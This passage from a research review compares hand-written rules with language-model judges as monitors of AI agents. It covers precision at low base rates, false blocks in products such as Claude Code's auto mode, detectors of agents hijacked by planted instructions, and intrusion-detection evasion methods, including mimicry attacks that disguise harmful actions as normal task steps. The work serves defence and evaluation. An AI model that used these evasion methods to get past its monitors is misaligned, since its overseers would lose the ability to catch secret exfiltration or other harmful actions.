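Only the first of these gives a model a clear advantage over a rule. Requests arrive in ordinary language, and a model can infer that fixing a login may require the login details while summarising logs does not. A rule would need a support ticket or form listing the type of fault and the service concerned. Some companies have such records, which makes the model's advantage smaller for them.

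The provenance rules discussed earlier with CaMeL would use the third fact. The first version of *AgentTrust* already uses the fourth in seven rules about sequences, one of which looks for an agent that reads something sensitive, encodes it and sends it out. Each test in Yang's sets consists of a single action, so the sets can't measure what these rules contribute, which is a large omission in an argument that rules can't handle context.

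In a harder version of the example, the planted instruction turns up during the genuine debugging session. Neither kind of monitor can detect the attack when the agent reads the secret, because the agent has a good reason to read it, and the request, the command and the secret are the same as they would be without an attacker. The harm occurs only when the agent sends the secret out, so a monitor has to catch it at that point.

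If the user is the thief and has invented the login fault, the request matches too, and a model that relies on it will miss the theft. A plain rule about which employees may read production secrets would still work, because it doesn't depend on intent. More generally, Schneider's result on monitors is that no monitor that sees only the steps so far can be sure what comes next.

Rules often receive only the text of a command because people have built them that way, but a policy engine can look up the same records, sources and history that a learned classifier receives. The classifier still has an advantage when the decisive fact is in ordinary prose or when nobody thought to record it.

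### The same facts for rules and model

Ravindran and Deochake come closest to testing this directly, because they held the information fixed and changed only what judged it. Besides the run-time test mentioned earlier, they tested the decision whether to install a tool. They collected 16 tools for agents, 8 harmless and 8 malicious. Each malicious tool was a real one modified to do something harmful, such as copying documents to an outside server, while keeping its original description and visible functions.

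Three monitors then decided which tools to reject: a set of logic rules, a hand-coded scoring system and an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b. Ravindran and Deochake gave all three the same structured facts, adding evidence in stages. The table shows accuracy at each stage.

| Evidence | Logic rules | Scoring system | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's description | 50% | 50% | 50% |
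| Plus its calls to the operating system | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Plus its effects in a trial run | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Plus analysis of its source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

With descriptions alone, the logic rules rejected five of the malicious tools and five of the harmless ones, while the language model rejected none. In both cases the miss rate and the false-positive rate add up to 100%, as expected when malicious and harmless tools have identical descriptions. The exact match is partly luck, since the tools were not perfectly paired (a GitHub tool had three malicious versions and a weather tool had none). Moving from descriptions to observed effects gained 38 points for every monitor, and all of them performed equally well at that stage. Source code then made the results worse, because it showed that some legitimate tools could do alarming things.

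All three monitors got every scenario right in the run-time test, which had 12 scenarios with a single tool call and 8 with a sequence of calls. In one sequence, the agent reads database records and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits each step, and both tools are harmless. The logic rules block the sequence because a sensitive read comes before an update to an outside service and no exception covers that flow.

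A perfect score on these twenty scenarios can't show that the three approaches would do equally well in use. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they describe the result as showing that the implementation matches the specification. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score on only twenty would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%.

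In these scenarios, at least, a model wasn't needed once somebody had supplied the right facts. But most of the hard work was marking the records as sensitive and noting that the task allowed network access, which somebody had done beforehand. In a real deployment, a person or a model has to do that work, and any mistakes would affect all three monitors.

The language model also depended on written rules. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the explicit rules and the list of risky combinations from its prompt but kept the facts, it judged 15 of the 20 scenarios correctly, blocking four harmless ones and allowing one harmful one. The scoring system, without its logic for combinations, allowed four harmful sequences. This suggests that a model doesn't reliably infer which combinations of permitted steps a policy should forbid.

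### How much of a written policy code can enforce

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tried to count how many of an organisation's requirements for its agents can be written as code, including rules that use context. They used the policies of two agent benchmarks: τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark used to test NOMOS and LEANGUARD, and CAR-bench, which tests voice assistants in cars. They treated each sentence as a possible requirement and discarded those that only gave information or had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. For each of the rest, they asked whether any of six kinds of check in ordinary code could enforce it.

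Code could enforce 42 of the 51 requirements in the τ²-bench policy and 17 of the 18 in the CAR-bench policy. It could enforce only 34 of the 57 in a third policy, for an assistant that handles medical records. Language models wrote that policy because the benchmark had none. Code could enforce 86% of the requirements in the two existing policies and 74% across all three.

Most of the checks are simple. A typical one confirms that the ticket an agent wants to cancel belongs to the customer who is asking. Only 5 of the 93 enforceable requirements needed more complex checks, such as tracking the order of events or the flow of data. When the policy was only in the prompt, GPT-5 broke these simple requirements in 20% of airline tasks and GPT-4o in 52%. The checks stopped these violations by design, and task success did not fall.

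Hong and colleagues sorted the requirements that code could not enforce into four groups.

- Manner: for instance, a medical assistant should stay neutral.
- Invention: the agent should not give information that neither the user nor a tool supplied.
- Procedure: the agent should collect details in a set order during the conversation.
- Common sense: the requirement has a term that someone must interpret.

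The first two mostly concern what the agent tells people, so a monitor that checks only tool calls would miss violations whether it used rules or a model. The choice of monitor matters for the last group. One airline requirement forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A model can judge whether "what are you going to do about this?" counts as asking, but code can't. Hong and colleagues point out that a company could replace the requirement with a cruder one that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code could enforce that, but a customer who asked for some money back would get nothing until they replied with that exact word.

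The 74% is a share of sentences, and one vague sentence may govern more harm than ten precise ones. Hong and colleagues have not yet written checks for ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements because they lacked the necessary expert knowledge, such as the proper dosage units for each drug. They call their figure a conservative lower bound because they may have overlooked kinds of check that would enforce more. That is a fair description of what is possible, but less fair as an estimate of what a team would manage to build.

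The bigger limitation is the kind of agent. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 61% stated no requirements, while another 24% gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Just five had precise rules for the agent as a whole, and all five covered agents with a narrow job and a limited set of tools. None covered a general-purpose agent, such as a coding agent with a shell. Yang's twins are largely the raw commands that such agents run, where the arguments have no labels and there is often no record to check them against, so the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest.

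Vague expectations are a problem for models too. In one task from a benchmark for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a potential customer is "qualified", but in another it is supposed to answer a nearly identical question. Hong and colleagues could find no single requirement that fitted both labels. A monitor can't recognise a harm that the people in charge haven't defined, and a high score on such a test wouldn't show that the monitor works well.

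### Attacks newer than the rules

Even a well-specified policy is out of date when someone invents a new attack. Holm (2014), in *Signature Based Intrusion Detection for Zero-Day Attacks*, tested the assumption, once taken for granted in intrusion detection, that signatures can't catch attacks nobody has seen before. He ran 356 severe attacks against Snort, a widely used network detector, loaded with an old official set of rules. The rules predated 183 of the attacks and should in theory have covered the other 173.

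Snort detected 17% of the newer attacks on average and 54% of the known ones. Holm then examined how Snort had caught the newer attacks, how prone those signatures were to false alarms and how easily an attacker could evade them, and more conservatively estimated the detection rate for newer attacks at 8.2%. The old assumption that signatures cannot detect new attacks was therefore slightly wrong.

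Signatures catch some new attacks because those attacks reuse old methods. Snort's rule writers quite often come across a vulnerability that an existing rule already covers, according to Esler (2013), *Re: Zero day attack protection*, a message to Snort's mailing list from a member of the company behind Snort. The rule writers call this "prior coverage" and just add a reference to the old rule.

This suggests writing rules about what an action does rather than which tool does it. A rule against uploading files to unapproved addresses would cover an upload program released next year, provided the monitor can identify the upload, but a list of forbidden program names would not. Allowlists go further by blocking everything they don't list, so Holm's figures for signatures don't apply to a monitor that permits only four kinds of refund.

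The 54% figure is perhaps more worrying, because those attacks were not new. *Analyzing Root Causes of Intrusion Detection False-Negatives* (2019) gives one reason for such misses. Some attacks don't use the content of network packets at all, so a detector that inspects only the content may be unable to find them. It lacks the necessary information, as did the monitors that never received the Makefile.

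Snort now also has a learned component. *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML White Paper*, from Snort's vendor Cisco, describes a classifier that runs in parallel with the signatures and is meant to detect unknown variants of known vulnerabilities without a new signature or an update. This aim is modest, since a variant of a known vulnerability resembles something in the training data.

### Why learned detectors did poorly outside the laboratory

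Anomaly detection was supposed to catch much more than variants of known attacks. By 2010 researchers had published many learned detectors, but few organisations used them on real networks. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had succeeded at tasks such as recommending products and filtering spam but not at intrusion detection. Some of their reasons no longer apply when the monitor is a language model, but others still apply fully.

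They mainly argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic. This limitation hardly applies to language-model judges, because their training data includes a vast amount of writing about attacks and about ordinary system administration.

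Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. Unusual traffic isn't necessarily malicious, and whether it matters depends on the site's policy. Language models have narrowed this gap considerably because they can read a policy and give a reason for each verdict. But a judge still needs facts about the site, as DeepSeek's false alarms over routine commands showed, and a reason that sounds right is not always the real cause of the decision.

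Another difficulty was that network traffic differs so much between sites, and from hour to hour at one site, that a detector's definition of normal soon fails. Judges seem to cope better with variety than rules do. Between Yang's set of 630 actions and the set of 189, the rules lost 47 points of accuracy while Opus and Sonnet lost about 6. DeepSeek lost 17, so this is true of good models more than of models in general. The *AgentPolicyForge* monitor's false alarms on outside recordings suggest that smaller models trained for the purpose may cope less well. Even a capable model can do badly on ambiguous requests, as Ji and colleagues found with Claude Code.

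Two of the reasons still apply. The first is that errors in intrusion detection do more harm than a poor product recommendation, and so does an agent that deletes the wrong database. The second is that detectors are hard to evaluate. Researchers in 2010 still relied on public data sets about a decade old, partly because companies would not share real traffic, and good results on those sets were weak evidence of performance on real networks. Labelled examples of real harmful actions by agents are also scarce. OpenAI had to invent its dangerous requests, Anthropic had 52 real ones, and Yang's held-out set has 189 actions from a single project.

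Yang's tests also don't sort attacks by date, whereas Holm's did. A judge may score well on an attack partly because its training data described that attack. Repeating Holm's experiment with a language model, using only attacks published after the model's training ended, would show how much of that 85% remains.

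## False alarms when harmful actions are rare

When harmful actions are rare enough, a monitor can catch most of them and still be wrong nearly every time it flags something. This is true of both hand-written rules and learned classifiers, because precision (the share of flags that are correct) depends only on a monitor's error rates and on how common harmful actions are.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

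Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Of *N* actions, *bN* are harmful, and the monitor flags *c* × *bN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are harmless, and it flags *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels *N*:

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. The ratio of correct flags to false ones is often easier to work with:

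correct flags / false flags = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *c*/*f*.

The first factor is the odds that an action is harmful before the monitor examines it. The second, *c*/*f*, is the probability that the monitor flags a harmful action divided by the probability that it flags a harmless one. If harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 1,000 to 1, *c*/*f* has to reach 1,000 before half the flags are right. Because recall cannot exceed 100%, this requires a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower.

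### A million records a day

Axelsson worked through this for a small computer site with a few dozen users, whose machines write about 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

Suppose a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The odds of an intrusion are 1 to 50,000 before an alarm, and an alarm multiplies them by 100,000. That gives two correct alarms for each false one, or a precision of 67%. Lowering recall to a more realistic 70% reduces precision only to 58%. The false-positive rate has a much larger effect. If it rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even when the detector catches every intrusion, with around 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.

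Axelsson thought a site's one security officer, who probably has other duties, would soon ignore a detector if half its alarms were false, so the target was a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. In an earlier version of the work, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that even detectors with hand-written policies could meet this target while catching at least half of intrusions.

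The 2000 paper compared the target with published test results. All the anomaly-detection results had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Three detectors came close, and they were not all rule-based: one was the best signature-based system in a test for the US defence research agency DARPA, and two were learned methods that examined programs' calls to the operating system. Axelsson was wary of the signature-based result because the harmless traffic in DARPA's test probably resembled the traffic that developers had used to prepare their systems.

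### The same calculation for an agent

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's auto mode had a false positive rate of 0.4% and a recall of 83% in its tests on employees' real actions. It is therefore about 200 times as likely to block a harmful action as a harmless one. The table applies these rates to 100,000 checked actions, using assumed base rates of harmful actions.

| Assumed base rate | Harmful actions | Correct blocks | False blocks | Precision |
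|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

Half the blocks are correct when about 1 action in 200 is harmful. The recall figure is uncertain, but this hardly affects precision. When 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, recall between 70% and 91% gives a precision between 15% and 19%.

Nobody seems to have measured the true base rate of harmful actions. That would require labelling a random sample of an agent's actions, including the ones the monitor let through. But we can set a rough upper limit, because a monitor's correct flags cannot outnumber all its flags. Claw Times reports that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests it examined, so it rejected 0.9%. If it catches about 90% of harmful requests, as it did in OpenAI's synthetic tests, at most 1% of the requests were harmful. In the illustrative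 count from Trębacz and colleagues, with 7 rejections in 10,000 actions, the same calculation gives a limit of about 1 harmful action in 1,300, excluding any harm inside the sandbox. Both limits would be higher if the reviewer's recall were lower in real use.

Other published figures are less useful. Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones, but only among sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged.

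The harmful rate per action is also much lower than the rate per session. If one session in 50 contains a single harmful action, and each session has 200 checked actions, the base rate per action is 1 in 10,000. A base rate of 1 in 100 would mean an average of two harmful actions per session, which seems far too many for ordinary coding work. The lower rows of the table are probably more realistic.

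### How false blocks add up over a session

The more actions an agent takes, the more likely a monitor is to block a harmless one. If each harmless action has a false-positive rate *f* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block in *n* harmless actions is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, this chance is 18% for 50 checked actions, 55% for 200 and 98% for 1,000. A session with 200 checked actions would have 0.8 false blocks on average. Auto mode's quick first stage, with its 8.5% rate, would produce about 17 on its own.

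In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A task with many unusual but legitimate commands may cause several false blocks, while a routine task causes none. Fewer sessions would then have a false block, but the affected sessions would have more of them.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a team at the software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its session transcripts and took this as evidence that the classifier was useful. It may well be, and one Gusto engineer said the blocks he had encountered made sense. But the 10% figure doesn't show how many blocks were correct, because at a 0.4% false-positive rate, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of a false block even if the agent does nothing harmful.

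### A pattern guard and a model judge

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) report the largest published difference in false alarms between rules and a model. They had language models write step-by-step records of coding agents at work, based on a catalogue of 127 kinds of incident. In the "rogue" runs, the agent departs from its task at a known step, for instance by sending out passwords or installing a hidden service. Each monitor read one step at a time and stopped at its first flag.

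The main test had 108 rogue runs and 108 clean ones. The pattern guard applied 847 regular expressions (text patterns) from public security rule sets. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini with a safety prompt. Felicia and colleagues calculated precision for a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger test set. The last two columns repeat the calculation for lower base rates.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 8.1% | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
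|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern guard | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 15% | 1.7% |

The pattern guard flagged clean runs almost as often as rogue ones, so a flag from it is almost no evidence of harm. Its recall is also misleading, because more than three-quarters of its alerts in rogue runs were false alarms, raised before the agent had done anything wrong. The judge did far better, but if 1 run in 1,000 were rogue, it would still raise about 59 false alarms for each correct one.

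Felicia and colleagues chose the 8.1% figure and call it conservative because other studies report higher failure rates, but those studies include benchmarks built to provoke failures. The rates in the table are per run, and a run in their data averages 12.7 steps. If errors are independent, a 5.6% rate per run corresponds to about 0.45% per step, close to auto mode's 0.4%. The two models may be about equally good on false alarms, although the tests are too different for a reliable comparison.

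Judge models can differ more in precision than their recall suggests. OpenAI's o4-mini had a recall of only 88% as the judge, but it flagged just 0.9% of clean runs. At a 1% base rate, its precision would be about 50%, compared with 15% for GPT-4.1-mini. This difference is very uncertain because o4-mini raised one false alarm and GPT-4.1-mini raised six.

### Is the pattern guard a fair example of rules?

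It is a fair example of generic patterns that nobody has fitted to the agent's work, but not of careful rules. The patterns match text that also occurs in ordinary code, and they don't depend on the task, where the data is going or what the organisation permits.

The result also depends heavily on the test. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the order was the reverse of that on the smaller set: the pattern guard flagged 18.6% of the clean runs and the judge flagged 36.4%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the larger set came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns, so its clean runs were unusually easy for the guard. They consider the smaller set unbiased. Their explanation is a good reason to distrust the 18.6%, but it explains less well why the judge did so much worse.

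Felicia and colleagues also tested a monitor closer to a written policy, with 23 categories of constraint, such as a ban on network calls to unlisted domains. It flagged 25% of clean runs and 24% of rogue ones, so its flags were almost useless for telling them apart. Replacing patterns with constraints therefore doesn't guarantee good results either.

Other rule-based monitors have raised far fewer false alarms. *Parallax* (2026) tested a layered monitor on 50 legitimate actions, including installing software, sending email and editing files. Its fixed rules and heuristics blocked none of them. With its learned layers active for every kind of action, the monitor blocked 18. A small classifier trained on the text of prompt injections caused 14 of these by misclassifying ordinary tool calls as injections. A larger evaluator that lacked information about the agent's situation caused the other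 four.

The monitor in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checked exact conditions, such as whether the customer had given consent, and raised no alarms on the 50 harmless conversations in each case study. By contrast, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites work in which formal monitors caught most attacks but raised false alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs.

The two perfect scores are encouraging, but they are weak evidence when harm is rare. No false alarms in 50 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Showing that it meets Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such cases.

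### Detectors of hijacked agents

Many studies report how well a detector ranks cases, which can completely hide the false alarm problem. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC stays the same however rare attacks become.

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on finished sessions in which a planted instruction had or hadn't taken control of the agent. The sessions came from two benchmarks: AgentDrift, whose sessions are synthetic, and AgentDojo, for which recordings of real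 models were available.

The table shows precision if 2% of sessions are hijacked. AlignmentCheck is a published prompt for using a language model to check whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set.

| Detector and benchmark | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier (AgentDrift) | 0.879 | 77% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence network (AgentDrift) | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
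| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 (AgentDrift) | 0.856 | 85% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 (AgentDojo) | 0.930 | 90% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (AgentDrift) | 0.817 | 87% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (AgentDojo) | 0.934 | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |

The simple classifier raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one, despite an AUROC of 0.879. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. AlignmentCheck flags a session if it flags any step, so its false alarms build up over a session, as they do with auto mode.

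Precision also depends on which harmless sessions are in the test. The simple classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless ones that are harder to tell from attacks. At the same 2% base rate, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck's false-positive rate was eight times as high on one benchmark as on the other.

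Auto mode's 0.4% is likewise a result for Anthropic's employees and their work. In Ji and colleagues' test with deliberately ambiguous requests, auto mode blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%) and 27 of 142 harmful ones (19.0%), according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. On those tasks, the actions it blocked were no more likely to be harmful than the ones it allowed.

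New tools can also cause false alarms. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all tool names from the trained detectors, to simulate an agent with entirely new tools, the simple classifier's false-positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% and the sequence network's from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training the network with some names hidden kept its rate between 5% and 7%. Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check any threshold on their own traffic before trusting the alerts.

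One detector that read the full session text raised no false alarms on AgentDrift. However, it had learned quirks of how the benchmark's sessions were generated, and on AgentDojo it did about as well as chance. A very low false-positive rate on a synthetic benchmark may mean only that the detector recognises harmless cases by some irrelevant feature.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gave monitors the harder task of predicting, from a series of innocent-looking steps, whether the last step would be unethical. It has 1,000 synthetic trajectories and reports precision at a base rate of 8%. This base rate is the approximate share of users' messages to chatbots that are malicious requests, which the researchers acknowledge is only a proxy for how often models misbehave.

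GPT-5.4 had a precision of 100% but missed 31% of the unethical trajectories. Google's Gemma3-27B missed 14%, but its precision was 35%. No model reached both a precision of 70% and a miss rate of 25% or less. GPT-5.4's precision might fall if unethical trajectories were rarer than in this test, where they made up about half of the total. It raised no false alarms on 500 ethical trajectories, but its true false-positive rate could still be 0.6%. If 1 trajectory in 1,000 were unethical, its precision could then be as low as 10%.

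### Why rules are not exempt

A rule's false-positive rate depends largely on how people write the rule. An allowlist flags every action that isn't on it, and most of those are harmless. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and an allowlist covers 95% of the harmless ones and none of the harmful ones. It flags all 10 harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones, for a precision of about 2%. The list would have to cover 99.9% of the harmless actions to reach 50% precision.

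Claude Code's older default worked much like this. It asked the user to approve any command that no rule allowed. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests, so at most 3% of them stopped a command. Approval doesn't prove that a command was safe, though, since many people approve by habit.

A short denylist has the opposite problem. If it flags 2 of the 10 harmful actions and no harmless ones, its precision is 100%, but it misses the other 8. Yang's list of 50 forbidden patterns behaved this way. More general patterns can catch more, but Axelsson points out that they also match more harmless behaviour. In the 1999 paper, he warns against any rule with "even a remote chance of triggering in the face of benign activity", including activity that nobody has thought of yet.

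Rules can avoid this trade-off when the condition matches exactly what the organisation wants to forbid and the rule engine has the correct data. If a shop never allows refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order, a rule comparing the two cards has no false alarms by definition. Using a model for the same check could only add errors. But this works only for harms that someone can define this precisely, and a customer whose old card has expired may still consider the block a mistake.

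False alarms from rules are also easier to remove, because they recur in the same way. An exception added to stop them may let a harmful action through, but the change is visible. A model's false alarms are usually more scattered, and rewording its prompt to fix one can cause others.

### What a false block costs

Defenders of learned monitors reply that Axelsson's target assumes every alarm goes to a person, whereas a blocked agent can usually try another approach. Anthropic says that a false positive in auto mode therefore leads to a single retry. Unlike a person, an agent doesn't become careless after many false alarms, so low precision does less damage.

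The costs in the earlier blocking formula, *M* for a miss and *F* for a false block, can show how much this matters. A monitor saves *bcM* per action on average and costs (1 − *b*)*fF*, ignoring the cost of running it. It is worth having if

*f* < *b*/(1 − *b*) × *c* × *M*/*F*.

The highest tolerable false-positive rate is inversely proportional to the time lost to each false block. Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, each harmful action takes eight hours to repair, and the monitor catches 83% of them. If each false block takes five minutes of somebody's time, the monitor saves more time than it wastes at any false-positive rate below 0.8%. If each false block causes only a 30-second retry, the limit is 8%. In the second case, the monitor would still save time overall if 99.8% of its blocks were false.

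A retry isn't always enough, however. If 3 in 7 false blocks end with a question to the user, as in OpenAI's illustrative count of rejections, each false block wastes about 2.4 minutes on average in this example, and the tolerable rate is 1.6%. Allowing retries then only doubles that rate instead of raising it tenfold. Seven cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, and some of those rejections were presumably correct. But the tolerable rate clearly depends heavily on the share of blocks that end with a question to the user.

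The same reasoning applies to auto mode's second stage, which lowers the false-positive rate by 8.1 percentage points but raises the miss rate by about 10. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the second stage is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 7,800 times as harmful as a false block. At 1 in 100, that threshold falls to about 78 times, and a team worried about serious damage might do better with the quick stage alone.

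Interrupting an agent can also do harm. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studied models that received a signal to rethink a step in their reasoning. In favourable cases, the signal could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve overall accuracy. But Llama-3.1-8B often abandoned correct reasoning when interrupted, so the signal had to be right at least 56% of the time to help. The study used reasoning problems, not tool calls, but an agent could similarly abandon a good plan after a false block, which would do more harm than a short delay.

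Both coding products reserve their more disruptive response for repeated blocks. Codex stops after three blocks in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI. Claude Code's limits are three in a row or 20 in a session. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, it would take about 5,000 checked actions on average to reach 20 through false blocks alone. Three false blocks in a row would almost never happen if the errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because an agent that retries a harmless action in a slightly different form may well be blocked for the same reason. When Claude Code runs without a user present, reaching either limit ends the run, so a cluster of false blocks can leave the job unfinished.

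*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* calculates how long a defender should wait after an intrusion alarm before acting on it. In simulations, a simple version of this waiting policy did better than acting after a fixed number of alarms. Waiting makes sense when the defender is watching a user over time, but an agent monitor can't wait to see what happens next if the proposed action would delete a database.

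The argument about retries applies only to monitors that block actions. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors examine finished sessions and send each alert to an analyst. Of 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks, the simple classifier would flag 203, and about 15 of those would be real. At ten minutes an alert, the analyst would spend just over two hours for each hijack found. Reading every session at the same pace would take more than eight hours per hijack, so the detector is useful even though 92% of its alerts are false. If only 1 session in 1,000 were hijacked, the analyst would need about 42 hours to find each one.

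## How each kind of monitor holds up against attackers

Willison objects that attackers keep trying until something works. If so, a miss rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may be a poor predictor of how a monitor will do against someone trying to beat it. Researchers in intrusion detection worked through much of this problem between 1998 and 2006, first for signatures and then for learned detectors.

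### When the monitor and the machine read differently

A network intrusion detector reads copies of packets, the small units in which computers exchange data. It can't observe what the receiving machine does with each packet, so it has to predict it. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) describes two ways this prediction can fail. If the detector accepts a packet the machine throws away, attackers can add material that only the detector reads, to break up the pattern it is searching for. If the detector throws away a packet the machine accepts, it misses any part of the attack in that packet. Making the detector stricter reduces the first problem but makes the second worse.

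More careful programming removes some of these mismatches, but others depend on facts that the traffic doesn't contain, such as which operating system the receiving machine runs or whether it has just run out of memory. Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular commercial detectors and found all four vulnerable to every class of attack in the paper. The detectors were matching signatures against the wrong text, so better signatures would not have helped.

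A rule or a model that judges a shell command by its text alone has to predict what the shell will do with that text, though a model can recognise many more ways of writing the same command than a rule can.

Ptacek and Newsham also note that a detector that only reads copies of traffic "fails open", so if attackers crash or overload it, the traffic continues without it. An agent monitor sits between the agent and its tools, so its designers can make it fail closed, as LEANGUARD does when a record it needs won't load. But then attackers who can't get a harmful action through may still be able to stop useful work. Ptacek and Newsham warn that attackers can also provoke false alarms to distract security staff or turn automatic countermeasures against legitimate users. Any agent monitor that ends a run after repeated blocks is somewhat exposed to this.

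### Putting the input into one form

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed removing the ambiguity with a normaliser, a device that sits in the path of the traffic and rewrites anything that different machines might interpret differently. For example, if a sender transmits two conflicting versions of the same data, the normaliser can pass on only the first, so that the detector and the receiving machine read the same thing. Handley and colleagues went through the internet's basic protocols field by field and found more than 70 such corrections.

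They also considered other solutions. Running a detector on every machine would show what each one did, but it is expensive to install and manage. A detector could follow every possible interpretation, but the number can grow exponentially as ambiguous packets arrive. Treating ambiguity itself as suspicious would cause false alarms, because ordinary traffic contains a fair amount of strange but harmless data.

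Normalising has drawbacks too. Some corrections alter legitimate traffic and break diagnostic tools that depend on the original values. Attackers can try to overload the normaliser, and if it fails closed, this may cut off a site's legitimate connections. Handley and colleagues also found an ambiguity that normalising could not resolve.

Some agent monitors already do something similar. The original *AgentTrust* undoes common disguises in a shell command before its rules read it. This helps, but if the shell runs the original text, a disguise that *AgentTrust* can't undo will still work. Tools with structured arguments are closer to what Handley and colleagues had in mind, because the tool acts on the same values that the rule checked, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. Caper, which runs a command in a copy of the environment and reports the changes, is more like putting a detector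 on the machine itself.

### Attacks that look normal

None of this helps if the monitor reads an attack correctly but still classifies it as normal. Wagner and Soto (2002) studied this weakness in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, using a learned detector called pH. During a program's ordinary use, pH records the short sequences of requests the program makes to the operating system. It then flags any sequence it hasn't recorded.

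Wagner and Soto trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server and confirmed that it caught a known attack. They then wrote a program to search for a version of the attack made up entirely of sequences that pH had learned as normal, with harmless requests as filler. The first search found nothing because three requests in the original attack always caused a mismatch, so Wagner and Soto dropped them and had the attack create a hidden administrator account instead. After a few hours, the search found a version with no mismatches, so lowering the alarm threshold would not have caught it. The attack was easier to disguise because pH ignored the details of each request and treated opening a harmless file the same as opening the password file.

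They tested one attack on one program with one detector, and never ran the new attack against a protected machine. They describe this as "enough to establish the presence of a risk" but not to measure it. They also considered signatures much weaker than learned anomaly detection, because slightly varying an attack is usually enough to avoid matching a signature.

Other researchers responded by building detectors that examined more features of a program's behaviour, and one of these caught Wagner and Soto's attack. Inoue and Somayaji (2006) argue in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* that this improvement had too many drawbacks, because a detector that learns more features needs more training and more often flags legitimate behaviour that is merely new. Some researchers avoided these false alarms by deriving the permitted behaviour from the program's own code. But such a detector can't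 catch an attack that misuses features already in the program, and most of the attacks in the paper that founded this line of research were of that kind. Somayaji helped develop pH, so he had a stake in the dispute. The argument also relies more on a formal model than on measured error rates, but it is still a useful warning against judging a monitor by its resistance to a single kind of attack.

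Against a language model that compares each action with the user's request, the equivalent of mimicry is to make a harmful action look like a sensible step in the task. The attacks in the largest test of coding tools so far used this approach.

### Fixed restrictions in six coding tools

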